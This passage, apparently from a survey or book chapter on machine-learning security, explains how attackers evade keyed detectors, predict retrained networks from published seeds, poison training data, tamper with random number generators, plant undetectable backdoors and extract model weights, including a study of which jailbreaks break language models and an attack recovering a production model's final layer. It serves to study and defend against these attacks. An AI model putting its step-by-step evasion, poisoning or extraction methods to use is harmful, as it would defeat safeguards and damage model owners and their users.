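An attacker achieves model disclosure only by guessing correctly. An attacker who uses both features learns the true rule but disagrees with the site's model on a quarter of all pages, because the site's model is wrong on those pages.

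The wrong key can even make evasion harder. An attacker who guesses 01 looks for a defaced page that scores at most 50 for resemblance to defacements. Since the page is defaced, its resemblance to the site must be even lower, so the site's model always catches it. A defaced page picked at random would get through in 25 per cent of cases.

Queries, however, let the attacker rule out keys. Suppose the attacker submits a normal page that scores 40 for resemblance to the site and 25 for resemblance to defacements. Models with the keys 01 and 11 would label it correctly, but the site's model labels it as defaced because 40 is below 50. That answer rules out two of the four keys. The coin-flipping key 00 remains possible, but a coin would have only one chance in 1,024 of matching the rule for 10 on ten more queries.

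### Accurate models tend to agree

The key in this example hides a lot because it makes the detector much less accurate. A learner with both features would make no mistakes, while the learner with the key 10 is wrong on a quarter of pages. An attacker who has learned the true rule mispredicts the site's model exactly as often as that model is wrong, so the owner can only make the model less predictable to such an attacker by making it less accurate.

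Real attackers rarely learn the true rule, but accuracy also limits how much two imperfect models can differ. As with the switching spam filters, they can disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks on the same images with different random seeds and found that disagreement was usually well below this limit. The two networks disagreed about as often as each one was wrong, or slightly less. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier found nearly the same equality for pairs trained on separate data, with decision trees as well as neural networks and with training sets of various sizes.

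More data therefore helps the attacker as well as the defender. As the error rate falls, models trained with different random choices become more alike, and the key hides less. Networks that differ only in their seed may be more similar than models with different features, so a key might get closer to the upper limit than these pairs did, though it cannot exceed that limit.

For a web monitor, the limit on how often two models can disagree about defacements matters more than the limit for all pages. Almost every page is normal, so two detectors can agree on nearly all pages but miss quite different defacements. The learned test in the newspaper trial missed 18 per cent of defacements. Two such models could disagree on up to 36 per cent of defacements, if they never missed the same one. The key could therefore hide a good deal about which defacements a model misses, mainly because the learned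 test missed so many.

In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied sets of models that all perform nearly as well as the best one, typically within 1 to 3 per cent in accuracy. These models may rely on different features, and an attack on one may fail against another. In an experiment with criminal justice data, more varied collections of small decision trees withstood attacks better.

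Their defender, however, detects an attack and then switches to a model that resists it. A web monitor has to detect a defacement the first time, because if it fails, there may be no sign of an attack to react to. Hsu and colleagues also found that outsiders could reconstruct more of the training data when the defender disclosed more of the varied models. This would harm most organisations more than the owner of a public web site.

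### Poor keys

A key that switches features on and off blindly may leave the learner with useless ones. Bergadano and colleagues suggest testing each new model on examples held back from training, and drawing another key if the model does badly. They note that repeating this could take a lot of computing and might not end.

Rejecting keys also leaves the attacker fewer to consider. If only one key in a million were good enough, about 2<sup>108</sup> of the 2<sup>128</sup> keys would remain. That is still far too many to try, though the owner would have to train a million models on average to find a good key. More seriously, rejecting keys reduces the variety of the models. The test removes every key whose model makes many mistakes, and by the argument above, only those models can differ greatly from an accurate one.

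The number of keys can also overstate the number of different models. If the key only determines which features are used, as in the experiment with the simulated attacker, then 30 features without parameters give about a billion possible selections, however long the key is. Many of these selections may produce nearly the same model.

Bergadano and colleagues hoped that the difficulty of learning would protect the detector. With the right key, the owner would search a small family of models in which a good one is easy to find, while an attacker without the key would have to search a much larger family. They chose decision trees because finding good ones is hard in the worst case, but their own learner finds usable trees with a standard software library. If most keys give the owner a family in which a good model is easy to find, an attacker who picks a key at random will usually get such a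 family too.

### When the key only adds a small random change

In some cases, keyed learning is no more than a public model with a few secret changes. Suppose that any two keys give models that disagree on less than a share ε of inputs. The owner could then publish one key, *k*<sub>0</sub>, and let everyone train its model. With outputs written as 0 for normal and 1 for defaced, the site's secret model is

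$$f_k(x) = f_{k_0}(x) + r_k(x), \qquad r_k(x) = f_k(x) - f_{k_0}(x)$$

The correction *r*<sub>k</sub> is zero on all but a share ε of inputs. This is bounded randomisation, in which the defender trains a public model and then uses a secret random value to change a limited share of its outputs. An attacker who trains with *k*<sub>0</sub>, or with any other key, and ignores the correction achieves model disclosure with tolerance ε, so a longer key would not help the defender.

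The toy detector does not meet this condition unless ε is above one half, since the models for 01 and 10 disagree on half of all pages. A weaker condition limits only the average disagreement. The model for 01 disagrees with the models for the four keys on 50, 0, 50 and 25 per cent of pages, an average of 31 per cent. If this average is small, an attacker who can train with every key can combine the resulting models into one, and the site's model is again a small change to a model the attacker knows.

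An attacker cannot train a model for each of the 2<sup>128</sup> keys, but a hundred models with random keys are enough to estimate the share of keys under which any planned defacement would pass, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. Because the site's key is also chosen at random, a defacement that passes under 90 per cent of keys has a 90 per cent chance of passing on the real site. The attacker does not need the key, a copy of the site's model or any queries.

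How much an attacker would gain from this attack depends on whether the detector misses the same defacements under different keys. In the newspaper experiment, the detector missed a quarter of randomly chosen defacements. If it misses the same quarter under every key, an attacker who trains a few models will find those defacements and always succeed. If each defacement gets past under a different quarter of the keys, the attacker gains nothing by training models. In the toy example, where the misses vary with the key, the best defacement has a 37.5 per cent chance of getting past a detector with a random key, compared with 25 per cent for an average defacement.

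Bergadano and colleagues did not try this attack. They acknowledge that an attacker with plenty of data might obtain a similar classifier without the key, and they leave open whether anyone could predict the detector without trying every possible key. They could have learned a good deal about this by training on their newspaper data with a hundred different keys and comparing what each resulting detector missed.

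### Recovering the monitor's key

The attacks on KIDS relied on hundreds of outputs from the detector, but a defacer gets far fewer. The only visible sign of an alarm may be that the owner replaces the page with a temporary one, and by then the attack is over. Some attackers, such as a supplier's employee, may be able to publish harmless content on the site and learn whether it sets off an alarm. They would be better placed because they could test one feature at a time, as in the toy example.

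HMAC would give some protection here that KIDS lacked. An attacker who finds out which features the detector uses learns some bits of the stream, but cannot use them to work out the key or the bits for the next training period. For the current period, however, the list of features could be enough to train a close copy without the key. The attacker in the newspaper experiment succeeded 88 per cent of the time with little more than such a list.

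Bergadano and colleagues wrote in 2019 that key recovery needed further analysis for their method, but the group's later papers studied other questions. In *Keyed randomization with adversarial failure curves and moving target defense* (2025), Bergadano, Gupta and Crispo proposed two new ways of randomising a detector with a key and a strategy for changing the model over time. They measured how often attackers with partial knowledge fail to evade a detector at different false-alarm rates. On two public collections of intrusion data, their methods consistently did better than other forms of randomisation. In *Techniques and metrics for evasion attack mitigation* (2026), the same three authors reported similar gains from combining two techniques.

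These results concern evasion of intrusion detectors. As of 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to recover the web monitor's key, or to get a defacement past the monitor using models trained under other keys.

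## Retraining a neural network from its published recipe

A neural network can have something like the secret key that the web monitor's owner chose, even if nobody intended it to, because its training uses random numbers and the published recipe may leave out the seed. An attacker who has the data, code and settings but not the seed can repeat the training only with different random numbers. How well the copy predicts the original depends on how much the random numbers affect the trained network's behaviour.

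### Where two training runs part

Random numbers set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In image tasks, they usually also determine how the program shifts, crops or mirrors each picture before using it, a practice called data augmentation.

A seed fixes all these choices, but the results of the arithmetic can still vary. Computers round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. With four digits of precision, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in training, split long sums into parts and may add the parts in a different order each time. This affects trained models too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that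 OpenAI's models occasionally gave different outputs even with a fixed seed.

Training can amplify such tiny differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to some point, made two copies, slightly changed one, and then trained both with identical random numbers and arithmetic. Changing a single weight early in training reliably produced two different networks, while the same change later did not. They tested whether two networks had settled on different solutions by averaging their weights in various proportions and checking whether the mixtures did worse than the originals.

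### Fixing one source at a time

The 93.4 per cent figure in the first section comes from an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues. They repeatedly trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and separately controlled the starting weights and the order of the examples. The table shows the percentage of inputs on which the networks agreed.

| Inputs | Both differ | Same starting weights | Same order of examples | Both the same |
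|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.4 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 93.7 |
| Pictures altered to cause errors | 67.1 | 65.3 | 65.4 | 73.6 |
| Random pixels | 60.2 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 |

In the last column, only the GPU's arithmetic varied, yet agreement on ordinary pictures was just 0.3 points higher than when everything varied. An attacker who stole the seed would therefore have gained almost nothing on these pictures. On altered pictures, the seed raised agreement by 6.5 points, but only if the attacker could reproduce both the starting weights and the order.

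The networks were about 90 per cent accurate, and they disagreed with each other on somewhat less than 10 per cent of ordinary pictures. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in their pairs of networks. Agreement was highest on pictures that were typical of their class. An evader, however, uses altered pictures, and on these a retrained copy mispredicted the target about a third of the time. The copy is therefore unreliable for any single picture, but an attacker who can tolerate a few failures could still use it.

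More recent experiments differ on how much the arithmetic matters by itself. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) describes a program that learned to manage an investment portfolio. Repeated runs with the same seed on the same device covered about 70 per cent of the range of results from 100 different seeds. The returns from these repeated runs on the test data ranged from 83 per cent below the benchmark to 307 per cent above it. But returns exaggerate the differences in behaviour, because nearly identical portfolios can earn very different amounts.

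*The FID Lottery* (2026) attributes much less of the variation to the arithmetic. It studies image-generating networks, whose training also adds random noise at every step. Varying only this noise produced 77 per cent of the spread in image quality that came from varying everything, compared with 67 per cent for the starting weights alone and 51 per cent for the order of the data alone. These effects overlap, so the percentages do not add up to 100. Retraining 24 times with everything fixed still gave different networks, with weights typically 5 to 6 per cent apart, but the paper concludes that the intended random draws caused most of the variation in quality.

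*What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) reports that running one type of network with the same seeds, but on a different machine with different software, changed its accuracy about half as much as new seeds would have. An attacker who has the seed but not the original machine and software may face a similar discrepancy.

### Language models

Language models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate and still give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and gave them multiple-choice tests. Agreement between models settled at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, two models would then pick the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

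Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. They took base models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds for each dataset, and post-trained each base model twice. They measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts, then calculated how strongly these rates correlated between models.

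| What two models share, besides the post-training method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The base model itself | 0.984 |
| The dataset and the pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The dataset only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The second row comes from repeating one pretraining run twice with its original seed, code and data. The result was barely better than the 0.814 that a new seed gave on that dataset. Sharing only the starting weights or only the order of the data made no detectable difference.

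The base model is therefore far more useful than its recipe to someone trying to predict a language model's refusals. Many developers start from base models that anyone can download, so an attacker can get a very close copy by repeating only the post-training. Developers may also be unable to hide which base model they used. Chang and colleagues used 50 random prompts to identify which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from, and were right 98 per cent of the time. They knew all the candidates and used one post-training method throughout, so the task would be harder in practice.

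An attacker can still find effective jailbreaks without the base model. The 10 per cent of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7 per cent less often on a model from another pretraining run with the same data. But the best type of jailbreak for one model was also the best for the other in only 27 per cent of such pairs, compared with 67 per cent of pairs that shared a base model. The largest models in this study had one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

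### Poisoning a network before it exists

An attacker can also use trial training runs to influence a network that nobody has trained yet. In data poisoning, the attacker plants altered examples in data that others will train on, for instance by posting pictures online. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) aimed to make a future network misclassify one particular picture. In their example, an attacker wants a security system to classify one piece of luggage as safe. The poisoned pictures look almost unchanged and have correct labels, and the network works normally on everything else.

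An attacker can teach a network the wrong answer for a target picture by making small changes to other pictures in the training data. The attacker chooses the changes so that these pictures push the weights in nearly the same direction as the target picture would if it were added with a false label. Adding it would be simpler, but the attacker cannot do so. The attacker works out the changes using their own network, and the attack succeeds if the changes also have this effect on the victim's network, whose weights the attacker does not know.

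Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by altering 1 per cent of the training pictures. They trained eight victim networks with fresh starting weights for each of ten target pictures.

| Victim augments its pictures at random | Attacker allows for augmentation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% |
| Yes | No | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

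The attacker never knew the victims' random numbers. Augmentation, which randomly shifts and crops the training images, helped the victims only if the attacker ignored it. An attacker who applied random shifts and crops while preparing the attack found changes that still worked after most of them. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, altering one picture in 2,000 was enough to fool a newly trained network 80 per cent of the time.

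The type of network, or architecture, matters more than the starting weights. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared several poisoning attacks under equal conditions. Some of these attacks target networks that reuse the early layers of an existing network and train only a new final layer. The best of them succeeded 85 per cent of the time when the attacker had the same early layers as the victim, but only 8.5 per cent of the time against two other architectures. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that an older attack nearly always failed when the target picture was mirrored. Against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the method from *Witches' Brew* did best, succeeding 26 per cent of the time on average across three architectures. On TinyImageNet, another collection of pictures, it succeeded 32 per cent of the time, while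 an attack called Bullseye Polytope reached 44 per cent.

Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 test themselves and reported each architecture separately:

| Attacker rehearses with | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 network | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Two networks of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

A secret architecture is thus a weak key if the victim is likely to choose one of a few popular designs, because the attacker can practise on all of them. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned dataset to a Google service that trains networks without disclosing how, testing only one target picture. In one of five runs, the resulting network gave that picture the attacker's label, and in the other four the label was among its five most likely answers.

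The most direct way to rehearse the attack would be to calculate how every poisoned picture affects the outcome of an entire training run. Geiping and colleagues considered this intractable for deep networks in 2020. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents a way to do it. In each round, the program trains a new network from random starting weights, works back through the whole run to calculate how the poisoned pictures affected the result, and adjusts the pictures.

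Defenders can add random noise to the learning steps, a technique from differential privacy, to limit how much any single example influences training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding enough noise to reduce the attack's success rate below 15 per cent lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

### Predictable seeds

Some defences work only if their random numbers are unpredictable, but users may not know where the seed for those numbers comes from. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined the software used to build machine learning systems. By default, Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" as its seed, while the version of Keras inside TensorFlow draws a number between one and a billion. JAX requires users to supply a seed, which helps them repeat experiments but leaves them responsible for security. PyTorch normally gets its seed from the operating system,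 which draws on unpredictable physical events such as the timing of keystrokes. On 32-bit Windows, PyTorch uses the clock instead.

Prabhu and colleagues describe how a seed from the clock can undermine privacy in TensorFlow Federated, a system in which many participants train a shared model. The server adds noise to their combined updates so that nobody can infer another participant's data, but it seeds that noise with its start time in microseconds. A participant who can narrow the start time down to ten seconds has about ten million seeds to try, and can subtract the noise from the updates after finding the right one.

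An attacker who knows the seed can defeat this defence completely, because the program computes the noise directly from it. Knowing the seed barely helped to predict the clothing classifier, because a trained network also depends on a long series of roundings that the seed does not determine.

### Tampering with the random numbers

An attacker who can alter the random number generator does not have to guess anything. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) demonstrated this on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and calculates how far someone could change the input without changing that answer. If the attacker gives the noise the wrong distribution, the calculated distance is wrong too. A later section covers how robust such classifiers are.

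They modified the generator in NumPy, a popular mathematics library. The generator produces 64-bit numbers, and one bit in each number decides whether the noise is positive or negative. In the most extreme version of the attack, they set this bit so that all the noise was positive. For 28 per cent of the test pictures, the calculated safe distance was more than one and a half times as large as with the unmodified generator, and in the worst case it was 81 times as large. Earlier work on another set of pictures had found that, at twice the safe distance, an attacker has a 53 per cent chance of finding a change that alters the answer.

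The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, and the modified generator passed NIST's standard suite of randomness tests. Those tests examine the bit stream as a whole, while smoothing uses particular bits for particular purposes. Dahiya and colleagues therefore want NIST to update its guidelines for machine learning.

Their attack assumes access to the victim's software. To show that this is plausible, they recall that the US National Security Agency got a random-number generator with a backdoor into an official standard in the 2000s, and that the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products.

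Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that guards against weak seeds and tampering. It searches a library's code for every function that depends on random numbers, and has two modes for use while the program runs. The static mode replaces insecure generators and seeds with secure ones. In one test without privacy noise, this lengthened a round of training from 15 to 22 seconds. The dynamic mode also checks statistically whether the numbers follow the right distribution, which took 132 seconds. With privacy noise, the time rose from 55 seconds without the tool to 571 seconds with these checks. Checking only every tenth sequence and letting training continue during the checks cut this to 108 seconds.

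RNGGuard detected an attack that drew a network's starting weights from the wrong distribution. But each of its statistical checks uses only 100 numbers, so a subtler change might go undetected. Its warning threshold will also produce a false alarm for roughly one untampered sample in a hundred.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

The person who trains the network may be the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly build in a backdoor, then sell applicants advice on which small details to change to get approved. Here the attacker holds the secret key, and the bank does not know the key exists.

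In one construction, the company trains the model on the bank's data with the agreed algorithm, random Fourier features, which turns each input into a list of randomly generated features and then learns how to weigh them. The company cheats only by picking random numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can take almost any application and find a small change that reverses the decision.

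Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish this model from one trained honestly, even if the bank can inspect the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that a certain cryptographic problem is hard. A test that detected the backdoor would also detect the pattern in the random numbers, which would solve that problem. They also give a preliminary version for neural networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They leave open whether the method extends to other common ways of training, and whether these backdoors would survive a little more training by the bank.

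Since testing the finished model cannot help, they suggest controlling the random numbers instead. The customer could supply them, the company could prove that it drew them honestly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. In each case, the company would also have to prove that it trained the model correctly, which currently takes much more computing than the training itself. These remedies suit a customer who only rents computing power, but are much harder to apply if the company also decides how to train the model.

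### Publishing the seed

Researchers often publish their seeds so that others can repeat their work. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), for example, lists 42, 123, 456, 789 and 1024. An attacker who had to guess a seed would probably start with numbers like these. The software described in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) saves the seeds of every run automatically, but the manual warns that a repeated run may not reproduce every weight exactly.

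If the order of the arithmetic varies between runs, a published seed gives an attacker little help in copying a network. But *Beyond Model Capacity* notes that developers can make runs with the same seed reproducible by fixing that order, though this makes them slower. Anyone with the data, the settings, the seed and suitable hardware could then rebuild the network exactly and test attacks on the copy without querying the original. Making training easier to check therefore also gives attackers more reason to steal the seed.

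Scientists can mostly avoid the conflict between publishing seeds and keeping them secret. A claim about a training method should hold for many seeds, so they can publish the seeds of their experiments and use a different, secret one for a model intended for public use. But an auditor who wants to confirm that a particular model came from the declared data and honestly generated random numbers has to repeat that model's training, or get a proof that someone did it correctly. The owner could share the seed with the auditor in confidence, but then two organisations have to protect it.

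If such a seed leaks, replacing it means training the model again. One project that Chang and colleagues cite used about 15,000 GPU-hours to train a language model with seven billion parameters. The new model would also share many of the old one's weaknesses, so attacks prepared with the leaked seed might still work.

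## Copying commercial models from their answers

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the training data, settings and weights secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce it by retraining. But customers can send inputs, record the outputs and build a copy from them. Because they query the finished model directly, they also avoid the random differences between training runs described in the last section.

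### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a simple and popular model that turns a list of features into a probability. Suppose a lender uses it to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, based on income *x*<sub>1</sub> and existing debt *x*<sub>2</sub>, both on some convenient scale:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)}}$$

The weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and the constant *b* are secret. But anyone who sees *p* can undo the outer function, because

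$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation, and three answers are enough to find the three unknowns.

| Income | Debt | Reported probability | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 | *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0180 | −4 | *w*<sub>2</sub> = −4 + 1 = −3 |

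The attacker can now compute the lender's answer for any applicant. With *d* features there are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 answers are enough if no equation follows from the others. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not work here, because they reveal only *b* and the sum of the two weights.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy models trained on several public datasets, and the copies matched the originals on every tested input. Copying took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The cost depends on the number of features, not on how much data the owner paid to collect.

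Tramèr and colleagues also copied models through the public interfaces of two services, Amazon and BigML, after training the target models in their own accounts. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and cost seven cents. Copying another, trained on census data, took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, partly because Amazon sorted numerical features into ranges before using them. The researchers found the edges of these ranges by searching for values at which the output jumped.

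Decision trees need a different method, because their output does not change smoothly with the input. Each path through a tree ends in a leaf with its own label and confidence score. If the score has enough digits, it usually identifies the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time and checks whether the score changes, which reveals the tests along the path. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features and returned the prediction from the point where the tree needed a missing feature, so an attacker could uncover the tree from the top down. For one tree that predicted tax patterns, this cut the number of queries from about 101,000 to 30,000.

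For a neural network with one hidden layer, the equations have no direct solution, so the attacker adjusts the weights of a copy until its probabilities match the recorded ones. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy gave the same label as the original on 99.96 per cent of test inputs.

### Substitutes that fool commercial services

An attacker who wants only to cause errors can succeed with a much worse copy. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested this on MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and MetaMind gave them access to a network that read about 95 per cent of digits correctly. MetaMind did not disclose the network's design or how it was trained.

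The simulated attacker saw only labels and had no access to the training images. The attack went as follows:

1. Draw ten examples of each digit with a laptop's trackpad, and ask the service to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on these 100 labelled images.
3. For each image, work out which changes to the pixels would most affect the substitute's answer. Make a new image by changing the pixels slightly in that direction, and ask the service to label it.
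4. Retrain the substitute on the enlarged collection and repeat. After six doublings, the collection contains 6,400 images.
5. Use the substitute to alter other images so that it misreads them, and send these to the service.

Random noise did not work as a source of new images, probably because it looks nothing like a digit. The third step concentrates the queries where the substitute's answers vary most.

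The finished substitute classified only 67 per cent of ordinary digits correctly, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72 per cent of the altered images. When the attacker started from 150 images from a standard test collection instead, the substitute classified 81 per cent of ordinary digits correctly and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 per cent of the altered images. Papernot and colleagues also attacked models that Amazon and Google had trained on the same digits. Using 800 queries to each model and a logistic regression as the substitute, they made Amazon's model misclassify 96.19 per cent of the altered images and Google's 88.94 per cent. These rates include images that the services would have misclassified even without alteration, about 5 per cent at MetaMind and 8 per cent at the other two.

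The alterations were also fairly large. Each pixel could change by up to 30 per cent of the range from black to white, which leaves a digit readable to people but visibly dirty. In one test on the researchers' own network, changes of up to 25 per cent fooled it 22 per cent of the time, and changes of up to 50 per cent fooled it 85 per cent of the time.

A more accurate substitute did not necessarily produce better attacks. In an experiment with traffic signs, attacks built with a substitute that was 60 per cent accurate fooled the target about as often as those built with either of two substitutes that were 71 per cent accurate. An attacker does not need to know the target's answer to most inputs, as long as the substitute is sensitive to the same kinds of change as the target.

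Papernot and colleagues also tested defences that make a network insensitive to tiny changes in its input. These defences blocked attackers who calculated their changes from the defended network, but attackers who used an undefended substitute could still succeed. Training the target on strongly altered images worked better. After such training, images altered by the same amount fooled it 1.3 per cent of the time, and images altered slightly more fooled it 10.3 per cent of the time.

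### Recovering a network exactly

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher and tried to recover them from the network's outputs on chosen inputs. Their attack relies on a common type of unit called a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

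The output of a network of such units is like a flat surface with creases. Along a straight line of inputs, the output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, when the rate changes abruptly. An attacker can therefore find a crease by testing inputs along a line and looking for a bend in the output.

The attacker can work out a hidden unit's weights from the bend it causes. Suppose the unit computes max(0, 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − 3*x*<sub>2</sub> + 1), and the next layer multiplies the result by 5. The attacker measures the output's slope on both sides of a point where this unit switches on or off.

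- Along *x*<sub>1</sub>, the slope changes by 5 × 2 = 10.
- Along *x*<sub>2</sub>, it changes by 5 × 3 = 15. The two weights therefore have sizes in the ratio 2 to 3.
- When both inputs increase together, it changes by 5. If the weights had the same sign, it would change by 25, so their signs must be opposite.

The attacker must still find out which side of the crease the unit is active on. They can then calculate the constant from the crease's position. They can't recover the true scale of the unit's weights, but the copy can behave identically without it, for the reason given in the first section. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate the inputs to the second layer and repeat the procedure there.

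Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit-reading network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. On any input, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. They assumed that the attacker knew the network's layout, could submit any numbers as input, and saw the raw output in 64-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about 16 digits.

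For deeper networks, the slowest step was finding the active side of each crease. A layer of 256 units has 2<sup>256</sup> possible combinations of sides, far too many to try. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of units. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters, the new step took 30 minutes on a computer with 256 cores.

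### Recovery from labels alone

Most image classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "car". The label usually stays the same where the network's output changes slope, so the attacker cannot see the change. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gave the first attack that works from labels alone, but the attack's running time grew exponentially and the test networks had at most four hidden units.

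*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster attack. The attacker can locate the boundary between "dog" and "car" by repeatedly halving the distance between an input with one label and an input with the other. The boundary is flat between creases and changes direction where it crosses one, so the attacker moves along it until it bends. Enough of these crossings reveal the weights of the unit that causes the crease, much as bends in the output do.

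They tested the method on a classifier with four hidden layers, 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters. Recovering the weights up to scale and sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and finding the signs took another 8.5 hours. But they did not run the complete attack. They attacked each layer as if they had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly. To save time, they read some slopes directly from the network and left out the step that sorts the crossings by unit, which would have taken weeks in its simplest form. The classifier labelled only 52 per cent of images correctly, which is normal for this simple design but far below the best image classifiers.

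Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some units in deeper networks are active for practically every input, so the attacker never sees them switch and cannot measure their weights. In trained networks, the number of queries needed to see certain units switch grew exponentially with depth. Leaving such a unit out causes errors in the next layer that more data cannot remove. Ito and colleagues instead recover the combined effect of these units from the creases of the following layer. The copy may have different weights from the original, but it gives the same answers as long as those units stay on, so it is nearly as useful as the true weights for predicting the network.

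Low-precision arithmetic is a further obstacle because it makes the attacker's measurements of slopes less accurate. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, reduced this error by using all of a network's raw outputs instead of one. When a single unit switches, the slopes of all the outputs change in the same proportions, so each output gives another measurement of the same weights without extra queries. This helped most with 32-bit arithmetic. However, many deployed networks use 16 bits, and according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the exact attacks do not apply to the paper's own 16-bit image networks, which are also larger and have a different layout.

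The exact attacks are therefore still far from being able to copy the largest commercial models. But they show that a large number of secret weights offers little protection by itself, because the attacker can test one part of the secret at a time, as with the keyed intrusion detectors. Ito and colleagues point out that a good cipher prevents this by making any small change to the input disturb many of its nonlinear parts, while a network of ReLUs responds linearly to small changes.

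### The last layer of a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The length of this list is the model's width. The final layer multiplies the list by a large table of weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width, and this reveals something about the model. Take a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. Each answer consists of five scores, but the model computes all five from the same two numbers:

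$$\text{scores} = h_1\,\mathbf{u} + h_2\,\mathbf{v}$$

The lists **u** and **v** are the two columns of the final layer and never change. Only *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> depend on the text. An attacker who collects the scores for many texts will find that every answer after the first two is a mixture of those two. The number of independent answers equals the width. The answers also determine the final layer, except for an unknown mixing of its columns that an earlier layer could undo.

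In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to models that OpenAI was selling. The interface gave probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. The attacker could raise the scores of a few tokens until they appeared among the most likely, subtract the known increase, and repeat with the next few. For less than 20 dollars, this recovered the whole final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, and revealed their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars.

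OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack. One remedy is to stop customers from combining boosted scores with reported probabilities, which inconveniences only the few who have a legitimate use for both.

An attacker who has the final layer still cannot predict what the model will write, because that also requires the numbers *h* for each new text. These come from all the other layers, and the attack does not recover those layers.

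### Distillation

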